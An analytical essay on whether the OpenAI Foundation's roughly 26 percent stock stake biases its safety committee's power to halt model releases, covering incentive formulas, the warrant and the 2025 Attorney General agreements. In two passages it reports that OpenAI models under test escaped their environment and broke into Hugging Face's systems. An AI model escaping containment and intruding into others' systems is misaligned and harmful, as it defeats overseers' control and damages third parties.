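# A charity's power to halt AI releases when its endowment is stock in the AI company

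## Who holds the veto and what the charity owns

The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC (the company), which builds and sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. The Safety and Security Committee (the committee), a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the release veto, which is the power to delay or halt a model's release or require safeguards first. The Foundation also owns roughly a quarter of the company. This stock, together with rights to more of it, makes up almost all of the Foundation's endowment, the assets that fund its work. By holding back a model, the committee may therefore lower the value of the Foundation's endowment.

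### The charity and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to fund research on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the present arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit business that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its stockholders. The company's stated mission is the same as the Foundation's.

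Under OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, the charity would have held stock and given money to health care, education and science, with no more say over the business than a minority stockholder. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for most of a year. They agreed not to object to the restructuring on conditions that kept the charity in control. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection (together, the 2025 agreements).

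### Control and ordinary stock

The Foundation holds two kinds of stock in the company, one of which, the Class N shares, gives it control. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with narrow exceptions, to create other stock with a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Delaware's Attorney General secured the same powers of appointment and removal for the Foundation, according to Delaware News (2025).

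Ordinary stock gives its holders a financial stake in the company. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of this stock, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. They all own the same type of share and gain proportionally as the company grows. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more company stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

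The 26 percent measures the Foundation's share of the gains, and its right to appoint directors does not depend on that figure. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, concluded that the Foundation could sell its entire stake at any time and still control the company's board. Both belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, so they had no motive to present the arrangement favorably. Other commentators sometimes treat the 26 percent as a measure of control. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* says the stake means that the nonprofit's board has given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company, which would be a fair inference if each share carried an equal vote for directors.

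Nothing in the California memorandum makes the committee's release veto conditional on owning ordinary stock either. If the Foundation's money were in government bonds, it could still halt a release. It depends on the company's share price because of the assets it holds, not the terms of the veto.

This separation has some practical limits. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, but other stockholders can help to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can dismiss a director, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares help it to block such a vote. If all ordinary shares vote alike, its opponents need about nine-tenths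 of everyone else's shares while the Foundation holds 26 percent. If the Foundation sold all its shares, they would need only two-thirds of the total. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so a sale would weaken its control slightly but not end it.

To sell, the charity would also have to find buyers for one of the world's largest blocks of stock, in a company that is not yet publicly traded. Selling its ordinary shares would still leave it with the warrant, whose full terms OpenAI has not published.

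### The size of the endowment

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stock at about $130 billion on the day the restructuring closed, which implies a company worth around $500 billion. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained in December 2026, lists about $167 billion in stock and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights appear to be the warrant, since a Chinese news report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), lists the holdings as stock and warrants. That report says the total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

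Later values are estimates. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of it bought newly issued shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26 to 22.3 percent. The company reportedly raised a further $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). By the same method, the Foundation's stock would be worth about $275 billion at that price, though the company may have issued other shares in between.

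| Date | Holding | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Stock (26 percent) | about $130 billion | Taylor |
| 31 December 2025 | Stock | about $140.2 billion | Tax filing, via EconoTimes |
| 31 December 2025 | Rights to shares | about $26.8 billion | Tax filing, via EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | Stock (22.3 percent) | about $190 billion | Estimate by Not For Private Gain |
| November 2026 | Stock (about 22 percent) | about $275 billion | Arithmetic from the valuation in Deutscher |

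The Foundation's grants are tiny beside these sums. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.025 percent of its holdings at the end of the year. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. Even $1 billion a year is less than 1 percent of the endowment, while American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent. So the Foundation does not need a high share price to meet this year's grants. But the price does determine the scale of its later work, including the $25 billion it has promised for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. At the November valuation, a 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce the value of its stock by more than that $25 billion.

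The charity's financial interest took this form only recently. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit held about 2 percent of the earlier for-profit. The nonprofit also had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, which could have become very valuable but would have paid nothing until the business had earned enormous sums. The restructuring replaced that right with ordinary stock, whose value changes at every funding round. OpenAI presented the change as a strength, announcing beforehand that the nonprofit's continuing control would "be paired with an equity stake" of more than $100 billion, so that the charity's resources would grow with the company.

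### How the committee began

The committee predates the restructuring and started with much less power. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May of that year to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the organisation's safety processes. Management helped oversee itself, since the committee's four founding directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of OpenAI's technical and policy experts also sat on it, including the heads of security and of safety systems.

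Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee, which was made up of outside directors from the board. It gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until its concerns were addressed. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) attributes his departure to worries about conflicts of interest. Several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI had already left, including Jan Leike, who accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

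In October 2025 the Attorneys General required the committee to stay inside the Foundation when the business became a separate corporation with its own board. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

### From testing to release

OpenAI does most of the work of assessing whether a model is safe enough to release before the committee decides anything. Its main rulebook is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. The framework covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, notably in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research itself.

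The process starts with internal tests of what the model can do. If a model reaches "High", the lower of the framework's two thresholds, in one of these areas, the company may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If it reaches "Critical", the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Next, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the organisation, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the proposed safeguards are enough. It then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, makes the final decision.

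Under the framework, the committee then "provides oversight of these decisions", which sounds weaker than a veto. The 2025 agreements go further and allow it to stop a release even if the model has passed every threshold. OpenAI had not added this power to the framework by September 2026, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. In practice, the committee does carry out some form of review before a launch. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Kolter spoke of the committee asking for more data "prior to final review". It is less clear whether every release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The contract that defines its approval right is not public.

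Before the committee considers a release, the company's staff run the tests, its leaders judge the safeguards, and its management makes a decision. The committee can overturn that decision, but it relies heavily on evidence the company produces.

OpenAI went through the early steps in August 2026, after internal tests of Astra, a model in development, pointed to large advances in coding and cyberattack. Within days the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The existing version had left the safeguards for Critical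 models to a future update.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document alongside the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The newer document is narrower and applies mostly to models that the company releases to outsiders, but California can fine the company for breaking it.

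### The conflict and the two claims

An institutional conflict of interest exists when an organisation stands to gain from one outcome of a decision it is making, even if its individual members do not. A personal conflict belongs to an individual, such as a director who must vote on a contract with a relative's firm. A member of the committee could own no company stock and draw no income from the company, yet still be deciding on behalf of a charity that is richer if the model is released. Removing Altman from the committee dealt with a personal conflict, but the Foundation's institutional conflict remains whoever sits on the committee.

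Critics claim that the stake biases the Foundation towards approving releases. A halt may reduce the value of the endowment, and with it the good that the charity can do, so its directors have a reason to find a model safe enough. Not For Private Gain similarly warned that the warrant's terms reward speed and might sway the committee's decisions on releases.

The opposing claim is that an owner bound to a mission can resist short-term pressure better than ordinary investors. The Foundation cannot lose its Class N shares to a hostile buyer, and it can wait many years for its stock to pay off, so a delayed launch should concern it less than a disaster that ruined the company. Taylor presents the stake as supporting the mission, since the company's success funds the charity's work.

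## How a stake could change a safety decision

Critics and defenders of the stake disagree about whether the committee would hold a model back when doing so would cost the company money. Comparing the gains and losses from holding it back shows how the endowment could affect the decision, and by how much.

### The decision with and without a stake

Imagine an overseer that owns nothing. The company has finished a model, and the overseer can approve the release or delay it while the company improves its safeguards. Delay has a benefit, *H*, which is the harm that the overseer expects the extra safeguards to prevent. It also has a public cost, *B*, because people who would have used the model in their work or studies have to wait. The overseer delays if

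*H* > *B*

Now suppose that the overseer is a charity with shares in the company. If the delay lowers the company's value, the charity's endowment shrinks and it can do less good. An overseer that cares about this delays only if

*H* > *B* + (*s* × *L* × *g*)

Here *s* is the charity's share of the company, *L* is the fall in the company's value, and *g* is the good the charity expects to do with each dollar. If everything is measured in dollars of public benefit, a *g* of 1 means a dollar in the endowment does a dollar's worth of good.

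The two overseers would agree about most releases. Both would delay a model whose dangers far outweigh its benefits and approve one that is plainly safe. They would disagree only when *H* exceeds *B* by less than the added term, so the larger that term is, the more often the stake changes the decision.

Suppose a delay would cut the company's value by 2 percent. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the company would lose $10 billion and the Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $2.6 billion. That is about 63 times the roughly $41 million that the Foundation gave away in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025) and 2.6 times the $1 billion that it planned to spend in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

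The loss looks modest relative to the endowment, though it seems enormous beside the grants, partly because they are so small. By available estimates, the Foundation's stock gained an average of about $2.6 billion a week between October 2025 and November 2026.

### Money as a mission good

The stake could affect even directors who aren't greedy, because the $2.6 billion belongs to a charity. Suppose, again for illustration, that the Foundation could save one life for every $10,000 it spent. Losing $2.6 billion would then mean 260,000 fewer lives saved. A director who took that figure seriously might approve a model of doubtful safety to save lives, and another director might want to block it for the same reason.

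OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May letter to California's Attorney General, argued that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits" (the PBC is the company). If charitable funding depends on the company's profits in this way, a delay that costs the company money also leaves less for the charity's beneficiaries.

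Counting this cost may not be a bias. If the money would cure diseases, losing it harms people, and an overseer that ignored the harm would be leaving out an effect of its decision. But there are good reasons to think that a director who counts this cost will give it too much weight.

A fall in OpenAI's value does not destroy an equal amount of good. If customers turn to a rival while a release is delayed, the rival's owners gain much of what OpenAI's owners lose. If customers buy nothing, they keep their money. The right value of *g* is therefore the good the Foundation would do with a dollar minus the good other people would do with it. This could still be large if the Foundation spends unusually well, but it is smaller than a director would estimate from the Foundation's grants alone.

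The Foundation also spends so little of its endowment each year that, unless it speeds up a great deal, losing 2 percent would mostly affect grants in the distant future. It is unclear how much those grants will matter. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and critic of the restructuring, quotes OpenAI's warning that it is hard to know what role money will play once AGI exists. Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Not For Private Gain noted this when it urged the Foundation to make grants faster.

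The release veto may be worth more to the mission than the endowment is. Before the restructuring, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, interviewed the legal expert Rose Chan Loui about why the nonprofit's control of OpenAI could be "priceless" in pursuing its mission. If so, a committee that approved a dangerous model to protect the endowment would be giving up the more valuable asset. Under the mission-only rule, the committee must disregard stockholders' financial interests, but a director may not see money for curing disease as a stockholder's interest.

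### How far the stake moves the decision

The formula can also show how much more dangerous a model must look before an overseer with a stake will delay it. Suppose a delay would remove the risk of one particular disaster but cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. The probability of disaster must be higher for an overseer with a stake to choose the delay than for an overseer without one. The size of the gap depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much good the Foundation expects from each dollar.

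| Harm if the disaster happens | Extra probability needed if a dollar does $1 of good | Extra probability needed if a dollar does $10 of good |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2.6 percentage points | 26 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.26 points | 2.6 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.026 points | 0.26 points |

On these numbers, the stake matters most for harms that are serious but limited. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the Foundation places a high value on its own grants, it could tolerate a much greater risk than a disinterested overseer would. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the stake should hardly affect an honest calculation.

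That is awkward for critics who worry mainly about catastrophe, but the calculation takes the probability of disaster as given. In practice the directors have to estimate it, with little evidence about events that have never happened. Suppose a director could defend any figure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for a $10 trillion disaster. Choosing the lower figure cuts the expected harm from $100 billion to $10 billion, a change about 35 times as large as the Foundation's $2.6 billion loss. If the stake does bias decisions about catastrophes, it probably does so by making the lower estimate more attractive. The formula can't be used to determine whether people's estimates shift this way, because that depends on psychology.

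### What a delay costs the company

The 2 percent loss was an assumption, and it is probably too high for a short delay. Investors value a company by its expected profits, and they give less weight to later ones. If they discount future profits at 12 percent a year, delaying all of the company's profits by two months would lower its value by just under 2 percent. Holding back a single model for two months would delay only some of those profits.

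A delay costs the company more if customers switch to a rival and stay there. It could also lead investors to expect more vetoes, and the company's value might then fall by much more than the sales it lost on one model.

Temporary falls in value should matter little to the Foundation if neither it nor the company is selling stock. If the company sells new shares while the price is low, some of the loss becomes permanent. Suppose the company had sold the $122 billion of shares it issued in March 2026 at 2 percent below their true value. The new investors would have gained roughly $2 billion at the existing owners' expense, including about half a billion from the Foundation. That is well below 2 percent of the Foundation's stake, but it gives the Foundation a reason to avoid delaying a release just before a sale. The company reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner (Not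 For Private Gain).

The committee could also want to avoid delays for a reason unrelated to stock. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI cited the principle in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to affect how AGI turns out, and argued that falling behind better-funded rivals would compromise its ability to ensure that AGI is beneficial. A director who accepts this will think any long delay harms the mission, even if the Foundation's whole endowment is in government bonds. The stake would add to the pressure to avoid delays, but selling it would not remove this concern about the mission.

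### When a release goes wrong

Defenders of the stake can reply that an owner also loses money when a release goes badly. A disaster could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. Allowing for this changes the added term in the formula to

*s* × *g* × (*L* − *q* × *D*)

where *q* is the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of a disaster, and *D* is the value that the company would lose in one. If *q* × *D* is larger than *L*, the whole term is negative and the stake becomes a reason to delay.

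If delaying a release costs 2 percent of the company's value (*L*) and a disaster would wipe the company out, the delay benefits shareholders once it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If the disaster would destroy only half of the company's value, the delay has to cut the chance by more than 4 points. So when a model poses a substantial risk to the company itself, even an owner that cared only about its shares would want a delay.

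But harm to the public does not always hurt the company much. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Four months later investors reportedly valued OpenAI at nearly 50 percent more than they had in March. The valuation might have risen further without the incident, and the models had not been released yet. Still, this case gives little support to the idea that investors reliably punish a company for serious safety failures.

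Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a disaster did $10 trillion of harm, the Foundation's entire $130 billion stake would equal 1.3 percent of that harm. Even the whole company, at its October 2025 valuation, would equal only 5 percent.

Suppose a delay would remove a 0.5 percent chance of such a disaster. The expected benefit would be $50 billion for the public and $650 million for the Foundation's stake (0.5 percent of $130 billion), but the delay would cost the stake $2.6 billion. An owner that considered only its shares would therefore approve the release. An overseer that counted the harm to the public in full would delay, unless waiting would cost the public nearly $50 billion.

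Ownership is therefore a poor safeguard against rare and very large disasters, where most of the losses fall on other people. To stop a release that risked such a disaster, the Foundation would have to act on its mission and against its interest as a shareholder. This problem remains even if foundations are patient owners, because an owner that waits decades for its returns still cannot lose more than it has.

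### The warrant

The coalition Not For Private Gain made a narrower claim about the warrant in November 2025. It described the trigger as a tenfold rise in value within 15 years, and wrote that this "creates an incentive for the nonprofit to favor speed" when the public might be better off with caution. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6 percent a year.

The claim depends partly on when the share price has to reach the target. OpenAI says the warrant will give the Foundation extra shares if the price has risen more than tenfold "after 15 years", and that the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds the target "at expiration (15 years)". On this wording, only the price in October 2040 counts. If the Foundation could instead collect the shares as soon as the price had risen tenfold, it would have some reason to get there early. The contract itself could contain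 exceptions, for example if someone bought the company before 2040, but OpenAI has not published it.

A share-price test in 2040 gives the Foundation little reason to hurry in 2026. If the price rose tenfold by 2032 and then fell back, the warrant would pay nothing. A two-month delay would matter only if it still lowered the price in 2040. Even on the coalition's reading, the incentive to hurry would be fairly weak, because the Foundation would lose its extra shares only if a short delay made the company miss the deadline.

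The target is also closer now, because the share price roughly doubled between October 2025 and November 2026, judging by estimates of the Foundation's stake. If the target is ten times the October 2025 price, growth of about 12 percent a year would now be enough to reach it.

A stronger criticism is that the warrant rewards risk. Suppose the company can take a cautious path, on which its share price rises eightfold by 2040, or a dangerous one, with a 40 percent chance of a twentyfold rise and a 60 percent chance of ruin. The average result is an eightfold rise either way, so the Foundation's ordinary stock gives it no financial reason to prefer either path. The warrant pays nothing whether the share price rises eightfold or the company collapses, but the dangerous path gives it a 40 percent chance of paying out.

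This incentive is strongest when the company looks likely to fall just short of the target. If the share price were heading for thirty times its starting level, the warrant would give the Foundation a large payout to protect, and so one more reason to avoid a disaster.

The warrant can also affect the endowment well before 2040. The rights to shares that appear to be the warrant made up about 16 percent of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. When a share price falls, such rights usually lose a larger percentage of their value than the shares do. A fall in the price after a delay would therefore reduce the endowment on paper by somewhat more than if the Foundation held only ordinary stock.

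### The earlier capped-profit structure

Before October 2025 the nonprofit held about 2 percent of the business and a right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI explained in its 2025 letter that the caps limited what employees and investors could receive. They also applied to the nonprofit's own stake, which it had received in exchange for transferring assets to the business.

If a delay cost the business $10 billion in profits, the nonprofit's loss under the old arrangement would depend on the profit caps. If total profits stayed below the caps, it would lose about 2 percent of that amount, or $200 million. If they went above the caps, it would lose the whole $10 billion, because every extra dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. With a 26 percent stake, it would lose $2.6 billion in either case.

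So the restructuring made the charity more sensitive to ordinary commercial results and less sensitive to extreme success. If the nonprofit had put the chance of profits passing the caps above about one in four, it would have expected to lose more from the delay under the old structure than under the new one. This calculation is rough because it treats the 2 percent as a simple share of profits and ignores how long the nonprofit would have waited for its money.

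OpenAI's profits may well have been more likely to exceed the caps than to stay below them. Thezvi cites the finance columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled only about $272 billion, but Thezvi thought this figure was too low and noted that OpenAI had since raised more money. He thought most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion, which is why he called the restructuring a theft from the nonprofit.

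The criticism that the nonprofit gave up too much in the restructuring is hard to reconcile with the criticism that its new stake discourages it from delaying a model. If the nonprofit gave up a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than its new stake, it used to have more money that depended on the company's success. A strictly rational committee that weighed its charity's wealth should have been more reluctant to delay a model then than it is now.

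The two criticisms are compatible if people respond more to wealth they can see. The nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). No funding round priced its right to profits above the caps, but anyone can calculate the value of its current stock from the latest valuation. The Foundation also has grant programmes and staff that depend on that stock, and a director can more easily picture losing something the charity already has.

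The caps also restrained the other investors, because an investor that had reached its cap gained nothing from further growth and had no financial reason to press for a risky release. Now that the caps are gone, these investors have more reason to object to a delay, and they have some power to remove the company's directors.

### What each side would expect to see

If the stake biases the committee, the committee's decisions should vary with the company's finances. Delays would mostly be short and affect products that bring in little money. They would be rarer in the months before a funding round or a stock market listing. The committee would be stricter about dangers that could hurt the company, such as a scandal involving its users, than about remote disasters that would mostly harm everyone else. Its risk estimates would also tend to fall just below the level that called for a halt.

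If the defenders are right, the committee would sometimes hold back an important model while rivals released theirs, for months if the safeguards were not ready. The clearest evidence would be a long, expensive delay over a risk that posed little threat to the company's value.

The number of vetoes is weak evidence of whether the stake biases the committee. A biased committee would rarely use its veto, but so would a strict one if the company expected a refusal and fixed its models beforehand. Kolter testified that the committee formally requested two delays and met no pushback, which also fits both accounts. A patient owner might get the delays it wanted without resistance, but so might a committee that asked only for delays that would do the company little harm.

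Comparing the committee's decisions before and after October 2025 would be more informative, because the charity's financial interest changed while the committee and its chair stayed in place. Fewer or shorter delays for similar risks after that date would support the critics, although the models also became more capable and the competition changed, which could have affected the decisions too. The comparison would require the date and length of each delay and the concern behind it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose when and how the committee had used its power.

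## What the agreements require and who applies them

In the 2025 agreements, the Attorneys General of California and Delaware tried to keep the share price from influencing OpenAI's safety decisions. They limited the interests directors may consider and specified what the committee can order, what its chair can see, and how many of the Foundation's directors must stay off the company's board.

### The six paragraphs on safety decisions

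Six of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are directly relevant to the release veto. Delaware secured closely matching terms.

Paragraph 8 commits the company to the mission-only rule, a clause in its certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document). Under the clause, directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause covers decisions by the company's board and by the committee's members.

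By default, Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of other people the business affects. This gives them more freedom than a duty to put the mission first. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's directors would have no such overriding duty unless the company wrote one into its certificate. They now have one on safety, but not when they set prices or raise money. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* calls the result a hybrid, because directors still balance the mission with stockholders' interests on matters other than safety.

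Under paragraph 9, the committee remains part of the Foundation. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation, so the Foundation and the company agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring.

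Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to be a member of the Foundation's board but not of the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information those directors are given.

Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that the company broke its Preparedness Framework. Its members could stop a launch because they distrust the tests or fear a danger the framework has no threshold for.

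The other two paragraphs address overlap between the boards. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to have a second director, besides the chair, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

### Whether future grants count as mission

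The Foundation is a stockholder, so the mission-only rule seems to exclude its interest in the share price. But the Foundation's grants also serve its mission, and the memorandum does not specify whether directors may consider the grants that would be lost if the share price fell.

On a strict reading, they must ignore the endowment completely. Paragraph 8 excludes the financial interests of "stockholders" and makes no exception for a charity that holds stock. The drafters were almost certainly aware of the Foundation's stock, because California consented partly on the basis that the restructuring was financially fair to the charity. The rule's purpose also supports this reading. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted OpenAI's public safety mission to have primacy and not "be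 diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC".

On a permissive reading, a director who thinks about lost grants is considering the people those grants would help, which is a mission interest. The OpenAI Foundation describes its grants as part of its mission work. Not For Private Gain (2026), though critical of the Foundation, judged the Foundation's choice of grant subjects to be consistent with its directors' duties. Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, those directors owe duties to the Foundation itself as well as to the mission and the public. A director could reasonably think that loyalty to a charity includes protecting its assets.

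Both sides can cite OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that the agreements require the company to publish. In it, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources for its mission, but promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

The strict reading fits the wording and purpose better. The permissive one would let directors consider much of the money that the rule was supposed to exclude. If a delay cost the company $10 billion, directors would have to ignore the $7.4 billion lost by other stockholders but could weigh the Foundation's $2.6 billion as lost grants. The added term (*s* × *L* × *g*) in the formula for an overseer with a stake would stay unchanged. The strict reading removes that term but still lets directors count the direct benefits of a release, such as help for patients or students.

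Even the strict reading allows some commercial reasoning. OpenAI argues that it must stay at the cutting edge to make AGI beneficial. A director who accepts this argument is thinking about the mission, and could approve a doubtful release because a delay would weaken the company, without breaking the rule.

A rule about permissible reasons also cannot remove the conflict of interest, because an expensive veto still makes the Foundation poorer, even if no one on the committee mentions it. The rule may stop directors from openly trading safety for money, but it is harder to stop money from influencing how they judge the evidence.

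In a study of OpenAI and Anthropic, the Harvard law professor Fried (2026) raises the opposite concern. Fried calls the people who control these companies "self-appointed mission guardians", because they raise money from investors and then decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only precedent Fried found was at Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker and former Unilever subsidiary, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

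This concern suggests an argument for the Foundation's stake. Because the Foundation owns a quarter of the company, it bears a quarter of the losses from its own mistakes, which gives it a reason not to block products carelessly. But this incentive works only if the directors consider the share price, and the mission-only rule forbids them to do so in safety decisions.

According to Fried's analysis, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can remove its guardians. OpenAI's stockholders can vote out some of the company's directors, but they have no vote on the Foundation's board, to which the committee belongs, so they could not dismiss Kolter over a veto they disliked.

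### Unpublished documents and undefined terms

Before its restructuring, OpenAI put the charity's purposes first throughout the organisation (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024). The mission now takes priority only on "safety and security", and Bracy pointed out that the company's articles don't define that phrase. The memorandum extends it to everything the committee's members do in that role, which is circular because their role is to oversee safety and security.

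The phrase clearly covers launching a new model. Whether it also covers a military contract, the pace of training, or how much computing power the company uses to monitor its own AI agents is less clear. Paragraph 9 refers to model "development and deployment", which suggests that the phrase covers at least some decisions before a launch. If the company classifies a decision as commercial, its directors may weigh the share price, and the committee might not see it at all.

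Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract, and what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The answers would show how broadly OpenAI applies the phrase. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests, so a committee that dealt only with releases might have had no say.

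Two documents would settle much of this. The first is a written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers. The memorandum quotes only a phrase from it. The second is the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to give California's Attorney General a copy, so the state should know what it contains.

The public can't tell how many members must agree to a veto, how long the committee has to decide, or what it can do if the company ignores its decision. Not For Private Gain called for the consent to be published in November 2025. Ten months later it repeated the request and also asked for the relevant contract language.

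### Who can enforce the rule

Most public benefit corporations face little outside enforcement of their missions. In a Lawfare discussion recorded before the 2025 agreements, one speaker said that only stockholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public benefit, and that none had ever been held to account this way. Stockholders are unlikely to sue a company for putting their interests ahead of its mission. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the AI company's board, so a majority vote to sue would have to include some of the people being sued.

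The two Attorneys General are therefore the main enforcers. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's Attorney General supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Not For Private Gain concluded that both can intervene if the committee lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

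Proving a breach would be difficult. A director influenced by the share price would probably still record that the model seemed safe enough, and might sincerely believe it. The memorandum does not require the committee to write down its reasons or report its decisions to the state. The Attorney General meets twice a year with a different committee of the Foundation's board and every quarter with the company's senior staff. The state can charge the Foundation for outside experts, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control.

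In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the Attorneys General to require a written record, made at the time of each important release decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. These records would let the state compare the committee's reasoning across releases, though they would not expose unconscious bias.

A legal commentary on LexBlog identifies two further weaknesses in the law governing companies with a mission. Delaware lets a company shield its directors from damages for careless decisions, and courts have no benchmark for judging how directors balanced profit with a broad public purpose. The mission-only rule helps with the second problem, because on safety there should be no balancing to judge. It does less about what the commentary calls "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint". For instance, if staff choose easier tests to meet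 a launch date, the committee may have nothing to veto.

Two tax rules that would put pressure on the Foundation to reduce its stake do not apply to it, because they cover only private foundations. One is the 5 percent payout rule, and the other generally stops a private foundation from owning more than 20 percent of a business. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name.

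In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He sued under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that apply to any business, so a court could decide the case without ruling on the mission-only rule.

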